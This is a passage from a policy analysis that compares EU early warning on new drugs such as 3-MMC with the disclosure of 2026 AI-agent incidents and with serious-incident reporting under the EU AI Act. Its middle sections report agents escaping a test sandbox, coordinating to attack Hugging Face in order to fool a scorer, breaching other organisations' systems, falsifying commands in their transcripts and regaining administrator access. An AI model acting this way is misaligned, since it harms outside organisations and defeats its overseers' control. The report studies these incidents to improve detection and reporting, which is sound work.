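The committee had good evidence that 3-MMC was available. Laboratories had identified it in 23 member states, and police and customs had made more than 8,000 seizures of powder, totalling about 2,790 kilograms.

The evidence of harm was weaker. Five countries had reported 27 deaths in which toxicologists confirmed that the person had taken 3-MMC. The EMCDDA concluded that the drug had caused or contributed to at least eight of them. Dutch investigators attributed two deaths to 3-MMC alone, but another person had died of carbon monoxide poisoning after taking it, and one of the Swedish cases was a hanging. The assessment also gives inconsistent figures for how many of the deaths involved other drugs, with 18 in its detailed section and "at least 13" in its conclusion.

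Deaths alone would not have clearly shown the drug's return. Of the 21 deaths with a known year, seven occurred in 2013 and only six in 2020 and 2021 together, although some of the latest cases may not yet have reached the agency. The change showed mainly in seizures of the drug, and also in Dutch reports of a sharp rise in poisonings where doctors suspected 3-MMC but had no laboratory confirmation.

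Four countries reported 14 poisonings with confirmed exposure. Four of the poisonings were life-threatening, and at least seven also involved other drugs. The committee found at least 291 confirmed poisonings in the scientific literature as well, but did not add them to the official figure because some of the same patients probably appeared in both.

Nobody had studied how the human body processes 3-MMC, what long-term use does, or how addictive it is, although France had reported two cases of dependence. The committee relied on comparisons with mephedrone and other controlled stimulants, and noted each time that the question needed further study. The agency was stricter about identification. Because some laboratories do not distinguish 3-MMC from mephedrone and 2-MMC, it left unspecified samples out of its seizure figures and counted poisonings without a specific identification only as suspected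 exposures. It also warned that the COVID-19 pandemic might have reduced laboratories' capacity to detect cases.

The committee concluded that the drug's harm to health was life-threatening and that its potential to spread "may be significant". The European Commission accepted this as enough reason to control the drug, while acknowledging that further research could answer many of the remaining questions.

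Other cathinones have needed even less evidence of harm. The figures below are the ones the Commission relied on in the two directives.

| Drug | On EU market since at least | Deaths with confirmed exposure | Non-fatal poisonings with confirmed exposure | Recent powder seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-MMC | 2012 | 27 | 14 | 740 kg in 2020 |
| 3-CMC | 2014 | 10 | 1 | 2,500 kg in 2020 and 2021 |
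| 2-MMC | 2013 | 8 | 1 | 45.7 tonnes from 2022 to 2024 (all forms) |
| NEP | 2013 | 63 | 5 | 11 tonnes since 2022 |
| 4-BMC | 2011 | 0 | 0 | 1 tonne in 2024 (all forms) |

The European Commission controlled 4-BMC because quantities of it had jumped and because it closely resembles stimulants already known to be dangerous. No deaths involving it had been reported, and doctors had only suspected it in three poisonings. The EU can therefore ban a drug without confirmed deaths or poisonings. AI assessors would find it much harder to argue from similarity to known dangers.

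### Does banning one drug create the next?

The main criticism of this system is that sellers respond to a ban by switching to a similar drug that is still legal. *New psychoactive substances* (Boneva, Bates and Akhgar, 2026) describes how producers make small changes to a molecule to stay outside the law, and 3-MMC looks like a clear example. After governments banned mephedrone, which has a methyl group at position 4 on its ring, 3-MMC appeared, with the group at position 3. The drug that has since arrived in the largest quantities is 2-MMC, with the group at position 2.

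In November 2021 the committee warned that controlling 3-MMC might encourage the manufacture of other substances, and noted that some online sellers had begun to offer 3-CMC within weeks of the Dutch ban. The agency also mentioned 2-MMC, of which authorities had seized just under 160 kilograms in total, nearly all of it in 2015. The EUDA figure for 2-MMC in 2024 alone was 33.4 tonnes.

A producer may not need a new drug to avoid legal controls. In 2019 Dutch police seized 350 kilograms of 3-MMC in a chemically masked form that the law did not cover and that could be turned back into 3-MMC in a few simple steps.

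Even so, the ban on 3-MMC cannot explain everything that followed. The total quantity of synthetic cathinones rose, but it should have stayed roughly level if sellers had only swapped one for another. EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026) gives totals of 4.5 tonnes in 2021, 27 in 2022, 37 in 2023 and more than 48 in 2024. Most of this came in a few bulk shipments from India. EUDA puts such imports at 106.8 tonnes or more between 2020 and 2024 and links the new supply route to the return of several older drugs, including 3-MMC before the ban. The bans probably influenced which cathinone the importers chose, but the new route probably had more effect on how much arrived.

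The timing is also hard to interpret because most member states had restricted 3-MMC well before the EU did, leaving no clear before-and-after comparison. According to Boneva and colleagues, just 78 seizures of 3-CMC, 3-MMC and a third cathinone made up 84% of the weight of cathinones seized in 2022, the year the EU ban took effect.

The same review describes mixed results after international controls on the sedatives etizolam and flualprazolam began in late 2020. Flualprazolam's share of the new sedatives seized in Europe fell from 21% in 2020 to 8.9% in 2022, and the reviewers think suppliers were moving to uncontrolled alternatives. But the quantity of etizolam seized hardly changed.

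### Group-wide bans and faster assessment

One answer to substitution is a generic ban, which defines a family of drugs by its core structure and covers every variation within stated limits. Suppose a law had banned every version of methcathinone, the parent compound of these stimulants, that has a methyl group or a chlorine or bromine atom anywhere on the ring. It would have covered 3-MMC, 2-MMC, 3-CMC and 4-BMC before most of them reached the market in bulk. Covering NEP, which differs in other parts of the molecule, would have required a wider definition.

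The EU list still names each substance. The EU regulation lets the agency and the committee assess several similar drugs together, but the agency must clearly identify the characteristics of each one. In 2025 the agency wrote three separate initial reports, and the committee then assessed all three drugs at one two-day meeting. Assessing drugs together saves time with those that have already appeared, but it doesn't help with drugs that nobody has made yet.

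Generic bans also have drawbacks. A broad definition makes it a crime to trade in molecules that nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless or medically useful. Sellers can also switch to drugs outside the banned family, as in the possible shift from nitazenes to orphines that EUDA (2026) mentions in its initial report on cychlorphine. But EUDA (2026) describes one orphine, spirochlorphine, as structurally related to brorphine and bezitramide, which are both already under UN control, so a generic ban based on those two drugs might have covered it.

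The EU has also tried to restrict precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. In April 2026 the Commission published controls on nine of them, and EUDA (2026) links eight of these to four cathinones, including 3-MMC and 3-CMC. The controls may hamper cathinone laboratories in Europe, 53 of which police dismantled in 2023, but they do little about finished powder from India. Producers can also switch precursors, and EUDA lists rapidly emerging "designer precursors" among the problems the new rules are meant to address.

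Faster scientific assessment, the other common proposal, would not remove the main source of delay. The committee's assessment of 3-MMC reached the Commission 29 days after the request, so even an instant assessment would have saved only a month. Shortening the legal steps that follow could save more. Starting earlier could save years, but it is hard to choose the right drug that early. The agency had known about 2-MMC since the mid-2010s and identified it in 2021 as a possible replacement for 3-MMC, but almost nobody was selling it then. When the initial report on 2-MMC reached the Commission in April 2025, the drug was already arriving in tonne quantities.

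## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using tools with little supervision, entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. These events are the closest AI equivalent to the drug network's poisoning reports, because each has a victim, a suspected cause and at least an approximate date. In most cases, there are also enough records to work out who noticed first and how long it took everyone else to find out.

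### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, reports that its staff had detected an intruder in its production systems earlier that week. They concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private code repositories, according to a technical report OpenAI later published.

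OpenAI did not know this at the time. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's announcement, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but at first nobody connected the alert to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

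OpenAI had been receiving warnings since May. That month, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the store offline, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They shut the store down and made repairs. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

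OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. An early warning system is meant to collect near misses like these. OpenAI did report the software flaw to the store's developer on 6 July, which suggests it treated the episode mainly as a security bug rather than as evidence of what its models had begun to do.

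### The Medicare statistics portal

In June another OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The best account of the incident is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a different health agency, then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The agent reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

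The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time (some accounts give the American date, 18 June). OpenAI discovered it only after the Hugging Face incident prompted a review of old training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for public tips about security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and reached the email on the afternoon of Friday the 11th. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, and the breach was in the news two days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker,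 2026) credited the government with revealing it.

The 97-day delay between the breach and the news had three causes. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI had not found the event in its own records. For the next 29, it knew about the event but was still investigating. It has since said that it wanted to give the agencies a complete account and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The last 14 days of the delay were within the Australian government. A dedicated contact point, like the national focal points that EU countries have for drugs, might have eliminated most of the last 14 days and perhaps some of the 29, but it could not have shortened the first 54.

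### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of add-on packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld, of its security team, posted on Twitter that RubyGems was dealing with a major attack involving hundreds of malicious packages and had paused new sign-ups. RubyGems had noticed the attack within about a day, but neither it nor the people who read the post knew who was responsible.

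Four months later, on 11 September, three outside researchers attributed the packages to agents that OpenAI was running internally (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). They had spoken to RubyGems but had no access to the agents' reasoning, and based their analysis on the packages, which anyone could download. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the findings in a blog post of the same title, points to three clues. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or fake email address. The agents were fetching the same sort of files, with similar tricks, as agents that had earlier misused abandoned wikis, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. The code also looked written by a language model. Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing, which seems right because anyone could have put "oai" in the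 package details.

Many of the packages gathered public documents from British government websites. Others tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a then-unreported flaw, which RubyGems patched in July. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether any of these attempts succeeded. OpenAI responded that the tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). The assignments may well have been benign, as researching medical spending is, but that does not settle what the agents did to complete them.

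According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were behind the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations: OpenAI could not find the event in its logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it found the event and decided not to contact RubyGems. A regulator would need to know which, because a legal duty to report puts pressure on a company that is withholding an incident but does much less about one that cannot find the incident in its own records.

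### Anthropic, Google and a shared testing firm

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, which record what a model wrote and did during each run. Anthropic found that three of its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations. It disclosed this on 30 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*).

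Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that worked on the tests. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Two of the three organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data. The models had relied on common weaknesses such as poor passwords rather than on unknown flaws, so the case is fairly weak evidence of new capability, and its main lesson concerns how the companies set up the test.

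Irregular was also testing Google's Gemini models. During an exercise in May, some of them got onto the open web and broke into the servers of three companies, apparently because of a mistake in the test's configuration. Google learned of this at the end of July and decided that it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the events in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Gemini took no information from the servers, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

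By the end of July, both companies knew about a similar failure in work with the same testing firm. The other company published at once, but Google stayed silent for about seven weeks. A count of public disclosures in August would have made Google's record look better, although Google only had a different view of what it needed to disclose. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

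Anthropic later described a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October. Models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data, or ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It calls the real-world impact minimal and does not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check whether the impact was minimal.

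### How long each case took to surface

| Case | Event | First noticed by | AI company knew | Affected organisation heard of the company's role | Public heard of it | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | By 12 August | 10 September (email sent) | 24 September | 14 weeks |
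| RubyGems | 11 May | RubyGems | Unclear | Around 11 September, from outside researchers | 11 September | 4 months |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Before 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of old tests (one victim may already have known) | Late July | By 30 July | 30 July | Unclear |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | End of July | Unclear | Mid-September | About 4 months |

The Hugging Face case was by far the fastest to come to light, largely because the victim noticed the attack and published what it knew, which gave OpenAI's staff something to compare with their own findings. RubyGems also noticed its attack quickly and disclosed it, but it took four months to match that attack to the agents that caused it. Noticing and disclosing an attack is therefore not enough if the company whose agents caused it is not looking for a victim.

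Most of the organisations were in a worse position than either of these two. Services Australia and at least two of Anthropic's three organisations did not know anything had happened. Their cases came to light only because a company reread its own logs, and both companies did so because of what happened at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not noticed its own intrusion, the others might still be unknown. The drug network also depends on luck, such as a hospital happening to keep a blood sample, but the hospital, the laboratory and the drug maker are separate parties, whereas in AI the company that made the agent usually also holds the evidence.

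### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face case

OpenAI did let outsiders examine some of that evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total between late July and mid-August. METR's findings and OpenAI's technical report both came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

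The original plan was a two-day visit. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their early drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the material.

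METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, and its creators estimate that this can't be done for 30% to 40% of the programs. The agents started looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

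To test whether the data were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. METR's account of that week is therefore fairly solid, particularly as Hugging Face's own records match it on when the attack ended.

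METR's account gives much less detail on why the attack happened and whether it will happen again. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and most of what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the safeguards were adequate. METR also could not run the main model again to test it under other conditions, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

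OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

The other serious limitation is that three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. The investigators never caught it lying,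 but they are not confident that they would have. They could have used another company's model if OpenAI had allowed it, or read more themselves if they had had more time. METR's counts are probably more reliable than its descriptions of individual agents' motives, because the counts depend less on AI summaries of long transcripts.

### Tying an event to a model

A forensic chemist can work out a molecule's structure from a sample alone, without help from whoever made it. Nobody who investigated the 2026 incidents from outside could identify a model this way. Hugging Face's staff recognised the work of an AI agent system, but the link to OpenAI came only when the two companies compared credentials and account names. Kitts and colleagues identified only a company. In both cases, the traces on the victim's side were not enough to show which version of which model had acted.

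Investigators need the developer's records to identify which models were involved. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, and cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. METR based this estimate on transcripts that OpenAI selected and labelled. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. This is good evidence, but because it comes from the developer, it is closer to a drug manufacturer's batch record than to an independent laboratory test.

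On the drug network's scale for grading exposure, the Hugging Face case would count as confirmed, because logs from inside the system show the models acting. The RubyGems case looks more like a probable exposure. The packages resemble the work of agents that OpenAI has acknowledged, and OpenAI came close to accepting that it had set the tasks when it described them as benign.

These records are less secure than a chemist's because an AI agent, unlike a drug sample, can alter the record of what it did. In the Hugging Face case, agents worked hard to do so. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one command that was not what it appeared to be. All of the falsifications it found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the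 system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important but could not rule it out.

It can also be unclear what counts as one model. Chemists with the right method can distinguish even closely related drugs such as 3-MMC and 2-MMC, but AI developers save many versions of a model as they train it, and build others from those. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July. A separate model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different late-stage training, had meanwhile used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. If an incident report named only the family, an assessor could not tell which of these models had done what.

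Even the exact version of the model would not be enough, because the set-up also contributed a great deal: the agents had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and a shared store through which they could find one another. The nearest thing to a reference standard would be a preserved copy of the model, with its tools and instructions, that approved investigators could run again under controlled conditions. OpenAI kept the model but encrypted it and withdrew access even from its own researchers. That is understandable after what had happened, but it means nobody can repeat the experiment.

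### Incidents before release

All five cases arose during training, testing or other internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own evaluations, Irregular was testing Gemini for Google, and the agents in the Medicare and RubyGems cases were internal. A reporting channel limited to products on the market would have missed all five. Whether a law requires such cases to be reported depends on how it defines a reportable event.

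Some of the most serious cases come from testing before release. This is unsurprising, because companies are then testing their newest models, often with safeguards off, on tasks that involve attacks. OpenAI says the protections in its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. METR thinks one of these protections, a filter for dangerous cyber activity, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this. An incident in testing can therefore be strong evidence of what a model can do but weak evidence of what a customer could do with the product.

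Regulators don't need incident reports to learn that a released AI system exists, but they may need them to learn about an internal model. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. Most outsiders first heard of it because of the attack. Similarly, when a laboratory in the drug network first identifies a substance, its report also tells others that the substance exists.

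OpenAI now publishes some of these cases voluntarily. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. It published the framework together with reports on six cases from the previous six months. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, all six arose in training or evaluation and involved unreleased models. They included models hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

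The scheme usefully covers the stage that a market-based channel would miss, and it includes events well short of a break-in. But OpenAI decides what qualifies and can change the rules when it likes, and readers of the list cannot tell what it omits. The timing does not inspire much confidence either, because OpenAI launched the scheme five days after outsiders published the RubyGems findings, while Australian officials were still deciding how to respond to an email.

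### From single cases to rates

The Hugging Face case was well documented, and it was enough to prove that hundreds of agents can organise themselves, without instructions from any person, and spend days attacking a real company. Before July 2026 a sceptic could reasonably have doubted this. However, collecting cases in this way, no matter how many, would not show how often such attacks happen.

To calculate a rate, an analyst needs to know how many runs could have gone wrong as well as how many did. Anthropic's figures give three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000, but the models could do damage outside only if someone had left the internet connection open. The relevant total is therefore the number of runs with a connection, which may be far smaller. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, and the number of those with a connection may also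 be far smaller.

Counting agents instead of incidents would be worse, because it would treat the 700 attackers as 700 separate failures. The agents were reading one another's messages, and of the 533 active on the board when the attack began to grow rapidly, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their decisions were far from independent, so for most purposes the attack is better treated as a single event.

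The dates are also misleading. Most of the known cases occurred between May and July, and most of the disclosures came between late July and October. Agents may have started to misbehave more in the spring, when more capable models arrived. But the Hugging Face incident also led two companies to search for cases, and searching uncovers more of them, just as toxicologists find a drug more often once they add it to their screening tests. Some incidents from before the searches are probably still undiscovered in the logs. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies in a risk report published shortly before the Hugging Face case, according to The Decoder.

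METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' work. If the method stayed the same from month to month, these logs could be used to estimate how often incidents happen. A company could have the same reviewers check a random sample of its agents' runs every month, whether or not there had been a scandal, and publish the sample size and the number of problems found. A regulator could then tell whether agents were behaving badly more often or companies were just looking harder for problems.

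## Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

In most of the 2026 cases, the AI company decided whom to tell and when. The EU's AI Act is meant to limit that freedom by requiring companies to report the most serious incidents to public authorities. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only the EU and China had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI.

The Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, or those built into regulated products such as toys. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The two duties have different recipients and timetables,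 and only the Article 55 duty is clearly in operation.

### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The Act classes software for sorting emergency calls as high-risk. Suppose such software labels a heart attack as a minor complaint. The dispatcher trusts the software, the ambulance comes late and the caller dies. The software's provider must report the death to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where it happened.

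Under *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after it or the deployer (here the ambulance service) becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days and a suspected link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. If the ambulance service learned of the death on 3 March and the provider began to suspect its software on 6 March, the provider would have to report at once, and by 13 March at the latest.

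The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves evidence, as a hospital does when it keeps a poisoned patient's blood sample. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission of the incident even if it takes none.

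This is a fairly low standard of proof, which suits an early warning system. The provider does not have to show that the caller would otherwise have survived. The dispatcher's part in the decision does not excuse the provider from reporting, because the Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly.

Providers will still report some injuries under other rules. For medical devices, and for certain systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights infringements. An official who read only Article 73 reports would therefore miss injuries to patients from AI medical devices.

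Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The law firm says authorities can also issue warnings and orders, or publicise their enforcement actions.

### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody before 2 December 2027 because of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU published on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

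The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. A law-firm briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for every remaining provision that was not postponed. On that reading, Article 73 is in force.

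However, Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those rules take effect, no system legally counts as high-risk, so no provider has to report under Article 73. Deployers' duty to tell providers about serious incidents is in Section 3, so it is postponed too.

The Omnibus also rewrites an exemption for older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the Chapter III rules start, the Act will apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The provider of a recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2026 and keeps the same design might therefore never have to report serious incidents under Article 73.

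Other dates in the Omnibus fit this reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, which would be very late if providers had already been required for a year to report what they found. But the Omnibus gives no date for Article 73 itself, so an authority could try to argue that lawmakers left it in force on purpose.

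The official guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished, although the Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus amendments. The draft does treat the reports as a warning system. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning for authorities first among their purposes.

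When the duty takes effect, some reports will go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, instead of a national authority. The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

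### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay it. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching it.

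The article sets no reporting deadline in days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the relevant part, Commitment 9, and the Commission's reporting template for these models.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
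| Recipient | Authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Causal link | Established or reasonably likely; suspicion is enough for a death | Direct or indirect; under the code, reasonable suspicion is enough for a death or disrupted infrastructure |
| Critical infrastructure disrupted | 2 days | 2 days (code) |
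| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days (code) |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days (code) |
| Other listed harm | 15 days | 15 days (code) |
| Follow-up | Complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Update every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution (code) |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| In force | Formally since August 2026, in practice probably from December 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

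Besides reporting incidents, signatories to the code must keep their records for at least five years and gather relevant information before anything has gone wrong. According to act legal, the Commission's reasoning is that evidence of how an incident developed is scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider notices the incident. OpenAI, for example, took about 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. A duty to keep track of events might have shortened that period, but a reporting deadline would not have, because it starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

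The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies somewhat more willing to report, although act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

### What makes an incident serious

Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

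- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list includes only consequences. If a model helped a novice make a nerve agent, that would not meet the definition unless somebody was hurt or another listed outcome followed. Near misses do not meet it either.

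The threshold is also vague. An early legal analysis, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, asked how authorities could apply it uniformly, since the reporting process depends on someone first judging an incident serious. In practice, that person works for the provider. Drug focal points use judgement too, but they have a list of concrete tests, such as whether the patient needed a hospital stay.

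It is also uncertain whether an incident is reportable only if the AI system malfunctions. Taylor Wessing (2025), summarising the draft guidance, describes a reportable incident as one in which a malfunction leads to harm. The Act's wording, "incident or malfunctioning", is wider. If a criminal asks a model to write an attack program and the program works, the model has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. A regulator looking for dangerous capabilities would want reports of such cases, so the wider reading is more useful.

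Cyberattacks are the largest gap in Article 3(49). The article does not mention them, so an attack counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. The code sets a separate five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.

A company could object, with some force, that a voluntary code can set deadlines but cannot enlarge a category that the Act defines, because only the Act and its amendments bind every provider. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the preamble to the Omnibus states that codes of this kind have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company has complied. If OpenAI broke Commitment 9, the Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 55 before fining it. The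 template for reporting under that article does not extend it. The draft guidance interprets Article 73, not Article 55, and even after it is finalized, the EU's Court of Justice would have final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

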